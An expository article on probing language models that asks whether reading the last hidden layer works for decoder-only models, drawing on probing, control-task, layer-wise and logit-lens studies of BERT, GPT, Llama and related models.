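# Does reading the last layer work when probing decoder-only language models?

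## What a probe reads from a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text or a blanked-out word. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers for every piece of the text, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on these internal numbers to predict a label they choose, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a review is favourable. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, the numbers carry information about the label. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 probing studies and found that 74% used classifiers of this kind.

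Probing studies tend to use a model's last hidden layer, as *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) noted. Much of that work concerns BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. According to Waldis and colleagues, researchers had tried 72% of all probing tasks on BERT, while newer and larger models were almost missing from the literature. Most large models today, including GPT and Llama, differ from BERT in design and training target. Does a probe on their last layer recover a label about as well as one on their best layer? Where it does worse, is the information gone, or only harder for a simple classifier to extract?

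### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT). It looks up a starting vector for each token, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden states of 768 numbers each, in addition to the ten starting vectors.

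Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the states of other tokens and adds the result to the token's own state. A feed-forward block then transforms that sum, one token at a time, and adds its result as well:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

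This arrangement is called the residual connection. Because each layer adds to the state, the state after the last layer equals the starting vector plus every layer's update. What an early layer adds can therefore remain in the final state, although later updates may cancel it or outweigh it with larger numbers. A matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

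### Encoder and decoder-only models

BERT is an encoder model, in which every token can attend to the whole text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by picking 15% of the tokens at random, replacing most of them with a placeholder, and having the model predict the originals from the context on both sides.

A decoder-only model, such as GPT or Llama, learns to predict the next token. A causal mask stops each token from attending to any later one. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token straight from the text. Attention pattern and training target are enough to distinguish decoders from encoders. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders with the same data and dimensions, and changed only these two things within a pair.

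Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at a given position in a decoder-only model depends only on the tokens up to that position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses this property to reconstruct texts from their last-layer states. In the sentence "The film was not good", the state for "film" cannot reflect the negation at any layer, because "not" comes later, whereas in an encoder it can. Only the final token's state can draw on the whole sentence.

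### From a sentence to an accuracy

The standard form of the linear probe comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Given a hidden state h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W is a matrix with one row of weights per label and b is a vector with one number per label. Training adjusts W and b while the model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure.

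Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states carry the sentiment of a sentence. The procedure in this example is typical, but the numbers are invented. She collects 2,000 sentences, half positive and half negative, and sets 400 aside for testing. She runs each sentence through the frozen model and saves one vector, such as the state of the last token after layer 8. With 768 numbers per state and two labels, the probe has 1,538 adjustable numbers. For "The plot was slow but I loved it", it might give a score of 1.2 to "positive" and −0.3 to "negative", which softmax turns into a probability of 0.82 for "positive". Training on the other 1,600 sentences adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. If the trained probe then labels 340 of the 400 test sentences correctly, its accuracy is 85%.

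Whether 85% is a good result depends on the baseline, as *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains at length. Guessing would give 50% here, but the baseline is often much higher. When Elazar and colleagues probed BERT for the names of people, places and organisations, their probe scored 93.5%, while always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1%. An untrained network is a stricter comparison. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small digit-recognition network before training it, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

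### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If "cucumber" is a noun in every training sentence, a probe can simply learn to recognise the word in the hidden state and label it a noun. Its accuracy then reflects its own capacity more than any grammar in the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for this. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

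Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks, with part-of-speech tagging as the real task. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of its own reached nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. This difference in selectivity is a large part of the case for linear probes.

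In the same experiment, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that word identity is easier to pick out in the first layer and that the probe relies on it. A half-point accuracy gap between two layers may therefore be weak evidence of which one represents the property better.

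Belinkov observes that control tasks suit labels on words, but that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences, because most sentences, unlike words, do not recur between training and test data. Researchers can sometimes randomise over something else that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes on states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where the obvious shortcut is a state's position in the chain. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat that control.

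Selectivity is also open to an objection in principle, because random labels that depend on the word can be read from any state that preserves the word's identity. A high control score therefore does not necessarily come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a prompt-based probe, which had appeared the most selective in other tests, scored 74.5% on random tags. Selectivity is best treated as a warning sign of memorisation, not as a measure of how much a model has learned about language.

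### Four choices in a readout

In the sentiment example, the phrase "the state of the last token after layer 8" describes a readout. A readout is the layer, token position, pooling and normalisation that together determine the vector a probe receives.

Some support for probing a late layer comes from image classifiers. Alain and Bengio found that probe error in one of them, ResNet-50, fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block to 31% after the sixteenth. But their probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to predict, and training pushes a classifier's last layer to make those categories linearly separable. A language model's last layer is trained to predict the next token, so training pushes it to represent sentiment only where that helps the prediction.

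Token position determines which part of the text the probe reads. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) probe every layer of several decoder-only models twice, once on the input tokens (the text being judged) and once on the output tokens (the model's answer).

Pooling turns the states at the chosen positions into a single vector. BERT puts a special CLS token in front of every text, and Devlin and colleagues used its final state for classification. Decoder-only models have no such token, and one at the front would be useless because a causal mask would let it attend only to itself. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) therefore reads encoders at CLS and averages over all tokens in decoders. The usual alternative is to use only the last token. With "The film was not good", the average includes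 three states that the model computed before it reached "not".

Language models normalise their states before each block, either by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (LayerNorm) or, as in Llama 2, by dividing by the root mean square (RMSNorm). They commonly normalise once more just before the unembedding, so "the last-layer state" can mean the vector before or after that step. Researchers may standardise the vectors again before training the probe. Standardising affects the result whenever training penalises large weights, because a coordinate with a small range otherwise needs a large weight to influence the probe's output.

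Saying that a probe reads the last layer specifies only one of these choices. Two teams could both read the last layer and still feed their probes quite different vectors, if one used the last token's vector after normalisation and the other used an average across tokens before normalisation.

### Present, accessible, used

Researchers draw three different conclusions from probe accuracy, and the evidence for them is of very unequal strength.

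The weakest claim a probe can support is that the information is present in the hidden states. For a decoder-only model, this is close to a mathematical certainty. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard initialisation and training, two different prompts produce different last-token states at the final layer with probability one. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. In ordinary cases, any label that can be determined from the text can therefore, in principle, be determined from the last token's state at the final layer. Exceptions can be engineered, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, and the proof does not cover coarsely rounded states or states averaged over tokens.

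Information can be present in a representation but hard to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would let someone recognize the lion in time to escape. For hidden states, the corresponding property is linear accessibility, which is how well a linear probe can recover a label from them.

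Some researchers reject the restriction to simple probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on that quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the best probe available. Their argument is sound for mutual information but of little help in comparing layers, because if every layer preserves the text, a strong enough probe with enough data will score about the same on all of them. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction. The accuracy of a linear probe is a crude measure of that ease, so a drop in accuracy between two layers means that the label has become less accessible.

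Probe accuracy alone cannsupport the strongest conclusion, that the model uses the information. To test for use, Elazar and colleagues removed information from BERT's states. They trained a linear probe, erased the directions it relied on, and repeated the process until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe for the beginnings of phrases had scored 85.1%, but erasing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss in word-prediction accuracy.

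They made these cuts just before the word-prediction step, and they suggest that phrase boundaries may be used in earlier layers. A result from much smaller models is consistent with this. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets and could decode nesting depth from the hidden states. Erasing the depth directions from those states did not hurt the models' performance on the harder versions of the task, but further interventions indicated that attention uses the same directions to match a closing bracket to its opening bracket.

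The separation is less clean in a full-sized decoder. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's layer-20 states into many small features. Some features carried weight in the probe and also influenced the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting sets of these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, while deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% and deleting random features flipped 1%. Over five repetitions the gap narrowed to 10.5% for the shared features and 5.9% for the probe-only features, so the probe-only features had some effect on the answers.

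## How well the last layer serves in encoder models

The habit of probing the last layer comes from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to one task. To use BERT for classification, Devlin and colleagues attached a small new classifier, called a task head, to the final CLS state and trained the head and the network together. CLS was an obvious place for the head because BERT's second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, had already used a classifier on that state to predict whether two passages followed each other in the source text. Fine-tuning can change every layer to make the label easier to read from the one vector that the head receives.

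Unlike fine-tuning, probing leaves the network frozen, so the last layer can't adapt to the task. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze BERT in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* so that the model couldn't rearrange its states to suit the task. The last layer of a frozen encoder was trained only for the pretraining tasks, so the practice of putting task heads there is a weak reason to probe it.

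In fine-tuning, the task head usually reads the first-token (CLS) state at the last layer, and probing studies have kept different parts of this setup. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, kept the first-token state but probed it at all 12 layers of 25 models, 20 of which were deliberately damaged copies. For each of six tasks, they searched for the three probe results that best predicted a model's accuracy after fine-tuning. Only 3 of the 18 selected results came from layer 12. Some of the 18 are probably flukes, because there were 84 probe results per model and so few models, but they don't single out the last layer as especially useful. Holmes, a benchmark of 59 models by Waldis and colleagues, kept the last layer but replaced the CLS state with either the state of a single word or an average over a phrase or sentence.

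Their survey of probing studies up to August 2023 also shows how narrow the testing was. Researchers had tried 72% of probing tasks on BERT, but only 42% on RoBERTa, a close relative with a better training recipe. Part-of-speech tagging was the most popular task, yet researchers had tried it on only 23% of the models. Some newer models, including the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 2, were almost absent from the studies. The field therefore formed any probing habits mostly on BERT, though these figures don't measure how many studies read only the last layer.

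### Where BERT's layers peak

Even in BERT, researchers knew early on that the last layer was not the best one to probe. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every layer of the 12-layer BERT-base and the 24-layer BERT-large. They used 17 tasks about words and pairs of words, some on two datasets, for a total of 21 scores per layer. No score peaked at the last layer of either model. In BERT-base the peak was usually at layer 8 or 9, and in BERT-large it was between layers 13 and 21.

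| Task (scores out of 100) | BERT-base, peak layer | BERT-base, layer 12 | BERT-large, peak layer | BERT-large, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (newswire) | 96.95 (layer 6) | 96.09 | 96.73 (layer 13) | 92.60 |
| Named entities | 82.71 (layer 9) | 80.64 | 84.44 (layer 17) | 74.83 |
| Type of semantic relation between two words | 93.18 (layer 8) | 90.10 | 93.86 (layer 15) | 85.98 |
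| Words joined by a conjunction | 43.93 (layer 9) | 39.34 | 47.76 (layer 17) | 34.38 |
| Whether two mentions refer to the same thing | 76.88 (layer 11) | 76.78 | 81.14 (layer 21) | 79.35 |

The peak-to-final drop is the score at the peak layer minus the score at the last layer. In BERT-base it ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 points and averaged 2.3. In BERT-large it ranged from 1.8 to 13.4 points and averaged 7.3.

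The larger drop reverses the comparison between the two models. BERT-large beats BERT-base on 19 of the 21 scores when each is probed at its peak layer, but loses on 19 of the 21 when each is probed at its last layer. Someone who probed only the last layers would conclude that BERT-large represents grammar worse, even though grammar is slightly easier to read from its middle layers than from those of BERT-base.

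Liu and colleagues suspected that a layer specialising in the pretraining task has less room for other information, because a hidden state has a fixed size. They tested this trade-off on versions of ELMo by fitting a new word-prediction classifier to each layer. In the version built from the same kind of attention layers as BERT, the top layer was best at predicting words, but layers below it did better on most probing tasks. They could not repeat the test on BERT because its pretraining code was not public, so the trade-off remained a hypothesis for BERT.

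### The pipeline and its critics

The best-known layer-wise result on BERT is about the order in which different kinds of information appear. Traditional language software was a pipeline that first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, identified who did what to whom, and finally linked mentions of the same person or thing. Tenney and colleagues used two measurements to look for the same order inside BERT-large.

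In the first, the probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights during training:

mixed state = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

Here h₀ to h₂₄ are one token's vectors from the starting vector to the top layer, the weights s₀ to s₂₄ add up to 1, and γ scales the result. A large weight on a layer means the layer was useful to the probe. The second measurement used a series of probes, each trained with access to one more layer than the one before, to find how much each new layer raised the score.

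Both measurements placed parts of speech in the lowest layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. However, most of the improvement in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed this difference to easy examples, which a probe can often guess from shallow cues in early layers, while hard examples need later layers. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them.

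Because these probes always saw several layers at once, the experiment doesn't show how accurate the last layer is alone. One hint is that adding the last one or two layers sometimes lowered the score, even though the probe was free to ignore them. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to the probe overfitting to distracting features.

The pipeline order has not held up well in detail. Tenney and colleagues themselves found sentences that broke it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes with access to only the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. When the probes could also use higher layers, which identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. A supposedly later step had corrected an earlier one. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same pipeline in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, but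 its closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging casts doubt on the sequence. The most informative layers were also consistently earlier in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one.

Elazar and colleagues also challenged the order by repeating their erasure test one layer at a time. When the input words were visible, erasing coarse part-of-speech information damaged word prediction most at layer 11, near the top of BERT-base, although a probe could read that information from every layer with more than 80% accuracy. So the layer where a label is easiest to read may not be the one where it matters most to the model's output.

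The layers that probe best in BERT may not be the best ones in other encoders. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, extended layer-wise probing to two relatives of BERT. One of them, ELECTRA, is trained to detect tokens that another network has replaced, and its linguistic information tended to be in deeper layers than in BERT. A fixed rule such as "use layer 8 of 12" would therefore have much the same weakness as defaulting to the last layer.

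### How much the last layer costs

The broadest test of the default is *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which probed every layer of 25 models on 13 datasets, using linear and small nonlinear probes and averaging the results over three random seeds. The tasks were classifying single texts and pairs of texts, rating how similar two sentences are, and answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the models had 66 million to 581 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

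The main figures cover 12 encoders trained to restore masked tokens or on closely related tasks, among them BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. The results form 383 groups, one for each combination of model, dataset, pooling and probe type. On average, the last layer scored 3.0 points below the best layer. It was the best layer in 23.5% of groups and among the top three in 38.9%. In a 12-layer model, a layer picked at random would be the best about 8% of the time and among the top three 25% of the time, so the last layer is a better choice than a random one, but it is usually not the best.

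The 3.0 points probably overstate the loss a little, because the best layer is the one with the highest measured score, and the highest of a dozen noisy scores tends to be partly lucky. Still, the figure agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for BERT-base seven years earlier, on quite different tasks. The location of the best layer also agrees with their findings, since the median peak in these encoders was at 73% of the model's depth, or about layer 9 of 12.

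Reading the last layer was therefore only an approximation even in encoder models, where the practice developed, though usually a tolerable one. A loss of two or three points rarely changes the conclusion about whether a label is readable, but it can easily change the conclusion about which of two models represents the label better. The loss is also much larger than average in some cases, including BERT-large. Batra and colleagues saw signs of this too. Their layer selector, which needs no labels, improved on the last layer most in DeBERTa, ModernBERT and the BERT-large variants. They point out that these models differ in more than size, so size may not be the reason.

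### Why pooling moves the peak

Across all 25 models, the depth of the best layer depended heavily on pooling. It fell in the final third of the model in 66.8% of runs when the probe read the CLS token, but in the first third in 61.1% of runs when the probe read the average over all tokens.

Some of that contrast comes from the tasks, because Batra and colleagues used averaging only for classifying single texts, where early peaks are more common anyway. But the gap remains within single-text classification, where some layer in the first third came within one point of the best score in 83.2% of runs with averaging and 20.6% with CLS.

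The arithmetic of a linear probe suggests why. Applying the probe's weights w to an average of token states gives the same result as applying them to each token and averaging the scores:

w · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n = (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₙ)/n

The probe in effect adds up evidence from individual tokens. In "The plot was slow but I loved it", the vector for "loved" points towards a positive label from the first layer, before the model has combined it with other tokens. Many topic and sentiment labels need little more than this word-level evidence. Later layers mix information between tokens and reshape the states for the pretraining task, which may add little to that evidence and may obscure it.

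CLS, by contrast, starts with the same vector for every text, so a probe on that vector can do no better than chance. CLS gets all its information about the text through attention, one layer at a time. Its first update can draw only on word vectors that do not yet reflect their context, so the meaning of a phrase such as "not good" has to be combined elsewhere, or over several layers, before CLS can pick it up. Batra and colleagues explain the contrast similarly, saying that evidence appears early in the tokens and CLS gathers it later, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

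As expected, tasks that depend on combining words peak at later layers even with the same pooling. With CLS pooling, an early layer came within a point of the best score in 20.6% of runs on single texts, 15.2% on pairs of texts and 5.9% on sentence similarity.

Pooling also affects the score more than the choice of layer does. In 107 comparisons on single-text classification that matched model, dataset and probe, averaging at its best layer beat CLS at its best layer 96.3% of the time, by 8.3 points on average. In the 383 encoder groups, moving from the last layer to the best one gained 2.4 points with CLS. Someone who searches all 12 layers but reads only CLS may therefore miss the larger improvement.

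### Encoders trained to compare sentences

Sentence encoders such as BGE, which search engines use to match queries with documents, come closer than other encoders to justifying the default of reading the last layer. They turn each text into a single vector and get extra training with a contrastive objective, which pulls the vectors of related texts together, such as a question and its answer, and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. In the sentence encoders that Batra and colleagues tested, the median peak lay at 92% of the depth, and at least a quarter of the runs peaked at the last layer.

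They give no mechanism, but the training target offers a plausible one. Masked-token training teaches the top state at each position to identify a word. A contrastive objective instead applies directly to one vector for the whole text. If that vector is the final CLS state, training pushes the meaning of the text into the state that a last-layer probe reads. Simple similarity measures must also work on this vector without any further network in between, which favours information that a linear probe can use.

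Batra and colleagues found that sentence encoders peak early under averaging. This explanation is therefore incomplete, because it predicts a late peak for encoders trained on averaged states, as many are. On the classification tasks they used, the vote among word vectors may be hard to improve on, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. With these early peaks included, the last layer scored 4.5 points below the best layer across all 82 groups of contrastively trained models, a larger gap than in the ordinary encoders. Contrastive training helps the last layer only if the probe also uses a suitable pooling method.

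The same study includes four small decoder-only models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the largest with about half a billion parameters. Their last layer was on average 1.6 points below the best, compared with 3.0 for the encoders. This is poor evidence that the last layer is a safer default in decoders, because Batra and colleagues tested the decoders only on multiple-choice questions, where the drop was small for every kind of model, at 1.2 points on average. Half of the 48 decoder groups are also labelled "CLS". If that means the first token, which in a decoder cannot reflect the question, no layer could have done much better than any other in those groups.

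## What the last layer of a decoder is trained to do

A decoder-only model predicts the next token at every position in a text. In "The film was not good", it has to predict "was" from the last-layer state for "film", and "good" from the last-layer state for "not". Pretraining normally optimizes the last layer's output only for these predictions, so even before probing, there is reason to suspect that sentiment or topic may be harder to read there.

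### From the final state to the next token

The final hidden state goes through one last normalisation and then the unembedding. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole path in one line, which in simplified notation is:

probabilities for token t+1 = softmax(W · Norm(h))

Here h is the state at position t after the last layer, Norm is LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and W is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised state, so a token scores highly when the two point in similar directions.

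Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the final state for "not" gives "good" a score of 4, "bad" a score of 3 and "the" a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. This loss is 0.33 if the text continues with "good" and 1.33 if it continues with "bad". Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all positions.

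The unembedding matrix has far more rows than columns, which limits what the final state can hold without changing the token scores. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper on faster text generation, points out that if the matrix has full rank, only one final state fits a given set of scores. Any change to the normalised state then changes the scores. If the state also recorded that the text is a film review, this would shift the scores of some tokens. The shift does little harm to the prediction if it is small or falls on tokens that were very unlikely anyway, but a large shift in the wrong place makes the prediction worse.

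### What reads the last layer's output

In the middle of the model, a token's hidden state feeds into the next layer at the same position, and later tokens can also attend to it. For example, layer 5 can use layer 4's state for "not" to compute its own states for both "not" and "good".

No later layer uses the last layer's output, and later tokens attend only to the states that earlier tokens had before the last layer. When the model generates text, a position's final state affects the next position only through the chosen token.

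The same holds for the training signal. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, split the total loss into one term per position and traced how each term affects the computations at earlier positions. A later token's loss does send gradients, the signals that tell training how to change the weights, back to earlier positions. But these gradients travel through attention, so they cannot reach an earlier position's final state:

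∂(loss at position j) / ∂(final state at position i) = 0 whenever j ≠ i

Pretraining therefore rewards keeping a text's topic or sentiment in a final state only if it helps predict the next token. When a positive review has reached the words "in the middle of", for example, the next token is probably "the", whatever the reviewer thought. The sentiment will matter again when the review reaches its verdict, but later tokens can get it from lower layers.

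Wu and colleagues showed with an artificial task that models can learn to store information in this way. At each step, a two-layer model received a random number. On some steps it had to output that number, and on others the sum of the sines of the ten numbers before it. Linear probes found that the model computed the sine of the current number in its first layer, even though it did not need that sine for the current output. When the sum was required on one step in ten, blocking the gradients from later positions during training raised the model's error from 0.016 to 0.97. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

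The result was weaker for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues found little evidence that small models such as GPT-2 do computation only to help predict later tokens, though such computation became noticeable in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. In the small models, most features that help predict later tokens also seem to help predict the next one. This overlap weakens the case against probing the last layer, because training to predict the next token then favors a final state that draws on many of the same features.

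### Two tests of the argument

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) came close to a controlled test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes, for which they could calculate exactly what an ideal predictor must track. They then used linear regression to look for this information in the hidden states.

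One of the processes emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't affect the next token's probabilities, but it matters for the token after that. In the model trained on this process, the regression could not recover the ideal predictor's information from the final layer. For another process, where differences in this information also change the next-token probabilities, the final layer represented the information well.

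Both results fit the argument. However, in the first model no single layer was enough, and the information could be recovered only from all the layers joined. The experiment therefore does not show that a label can be readable in a middle layer but not in the last. The processes also had vocabularies of only two or three tokens.

Another test is to attach the loss to other layers and see whether their contents change. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version trained further with next-token losses at shallow layers too. A linear map predicted the next token more accurately from every intermediate layer of the retrained version, by up to 22 percentage points. At the final layer, the original model did as well or better. This supports the premise that the loss attached to a layer affects what can be read from it, but it doesn't show whether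 the same is true of labels such as sentiment.

### How masked-token training differs

BERT's last layer is much like a decoder's. No later layer uses its output, and each final state is used only for the prediction made at its own position, except the CLS state, which was also used for next-sentence prediction. But BERT is trained to predict the token at that same position, while a decoder is trained to predict the next one.

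BERT is also trained to identify some of the words it can see. Its training replaces 80% of the tokens selected for prediction with a placeholder and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Nothing in the input marks which visible words were selected, so the final state for "film" has to be able to produce "film". A word's identity often indicates its part of speech, which helps a part-of-speech probe. In a decoder, the final state for "film" is trained to predict the next word, such as "was" or "is", so the fact that "film" is a noun matters only as far as it helps with that prediction.

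Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) gave an early account of this difference and measured it in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained the same six-layer architecture on the same data, once to predict the next token and once to restore masked tokens. They then sorted millions of hidden states into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a state's cluster revealed about the token at its position.

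In the next-token model, this information fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token grew. In the masked-token model, it fell at first, as the states absorbed context, and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues called these phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern for grammar, using tags that specify what a word combines with on its left and on its right. For each state, they checked how many of its nearest neighbours shared its tag. In the next-token model, the left-hand part of the tag grew more prominent in the lower layers and then faded, while the right-hand part, which concerns words still to come, became more prominent.

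Voita and colleagues concluded that next-token models might be a poor choice for pretraining, because their upper layers lose information about the text so far and have no access to the text that follows. The later success of next-token models counts against that prediction but doesn't affect the measurements. A more serious limitation for probing is that clusters and nearest neighbours show only which properties dominate the arrangement of the states, and a linear probe can still easily find a property that no longer dominates.

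### The logit lens

The logit lens is a simple way to watch a prediction form inside a model. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last:

logit lens at layer l = W · Norm(state after layer l)

After softmax, the result is the prediction that the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

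The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but less well on many later models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top candidate was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. They also found that the lens was systematically biased towards some tokens. To measure this bias, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages for the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

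The cause is that layers do not all represent the same thing in the same directions, and the unembedding fits only the last one. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed the tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear map to the state, with a separate map for each layer:

tuned lens at layer l = W · Norm(A · state after layer l + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b so that the tuned lens's output matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and made better predictions across the models tested.

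The two lenses can give very different results on the same model. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 32 billion parameters, Lombardo and colleagues used a tuned lens and found that the model's eventual choice was already the top candidate about 20% of the time after the first layer. With the plain logit lens, they found almost nothing until the last part of the model. The logit lens shows whether a state is already in the form that the unembedding reads, so a poor logit-lens prediction is no evidence that the information is missing.

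### How predictions form across the layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used the tuned lens to track next-token predictions through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The inputs were Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top candidate was one of the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", in more than 75% of cases, compared with about 33% in the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced nearly 80% of these early candidates.

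Predictions of grammatical words settled in earlier layers than predictions of other words. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners that became the model's final prediction first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20.

In the early layers, the plain logit lens shows the opposite pattern, ranking rare tokens highest. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its failure to decode early states. They also checked that the tuned lens does not favour frequent tokens merely because they appear so often in its training. When they cut the weight of "the" in the lens's training a thousandfold, "the" was still the second most common top candidate in the early layers.

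In the guess-then-refine account, the early guess may come partly from the lens. A lens trained to match the final output does best by falling back on overall word frequencies when a state contains little context. The finding is good evidence that early states hold little information about the specific next word, but weaker evidence that the model itself first predicts "the" and then revises its prediction.

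He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report that the improvement is remarkably even. They gave every token its number in the vocabulary list and used linear regression to predict the next token's number from the hidden states at each layer. Their measure is the share of the variation that the regression fails to explain, and they found that each layer multiplies it by roughly the same factor:

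unexplained share at layer l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × unexplained share at layer 1

For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% over the model's 12 layers. In every model in the main comparison, the logarithm of the unexplained share fell almost linearly with depth, with correlations of −0.98 or stronger.

He and Su's results support gradual improvement from layer to layer more strongly than an equal contribution from every layer. A token's number is only its place in a list, and when they shuffled the list, the decline remained but the constant factor was no longer clear. They also had eight text collections and generally used the one that gave each model the straightest line.

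The same regression supports Voita and colleagues' finding in larger decoders, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B Instruct. At deeper layers, it was worse at identifying the current and previous tokens and better at identifying the next one. It was also better at identifying the token after that, which does not follow from the simple version of the structural argument.

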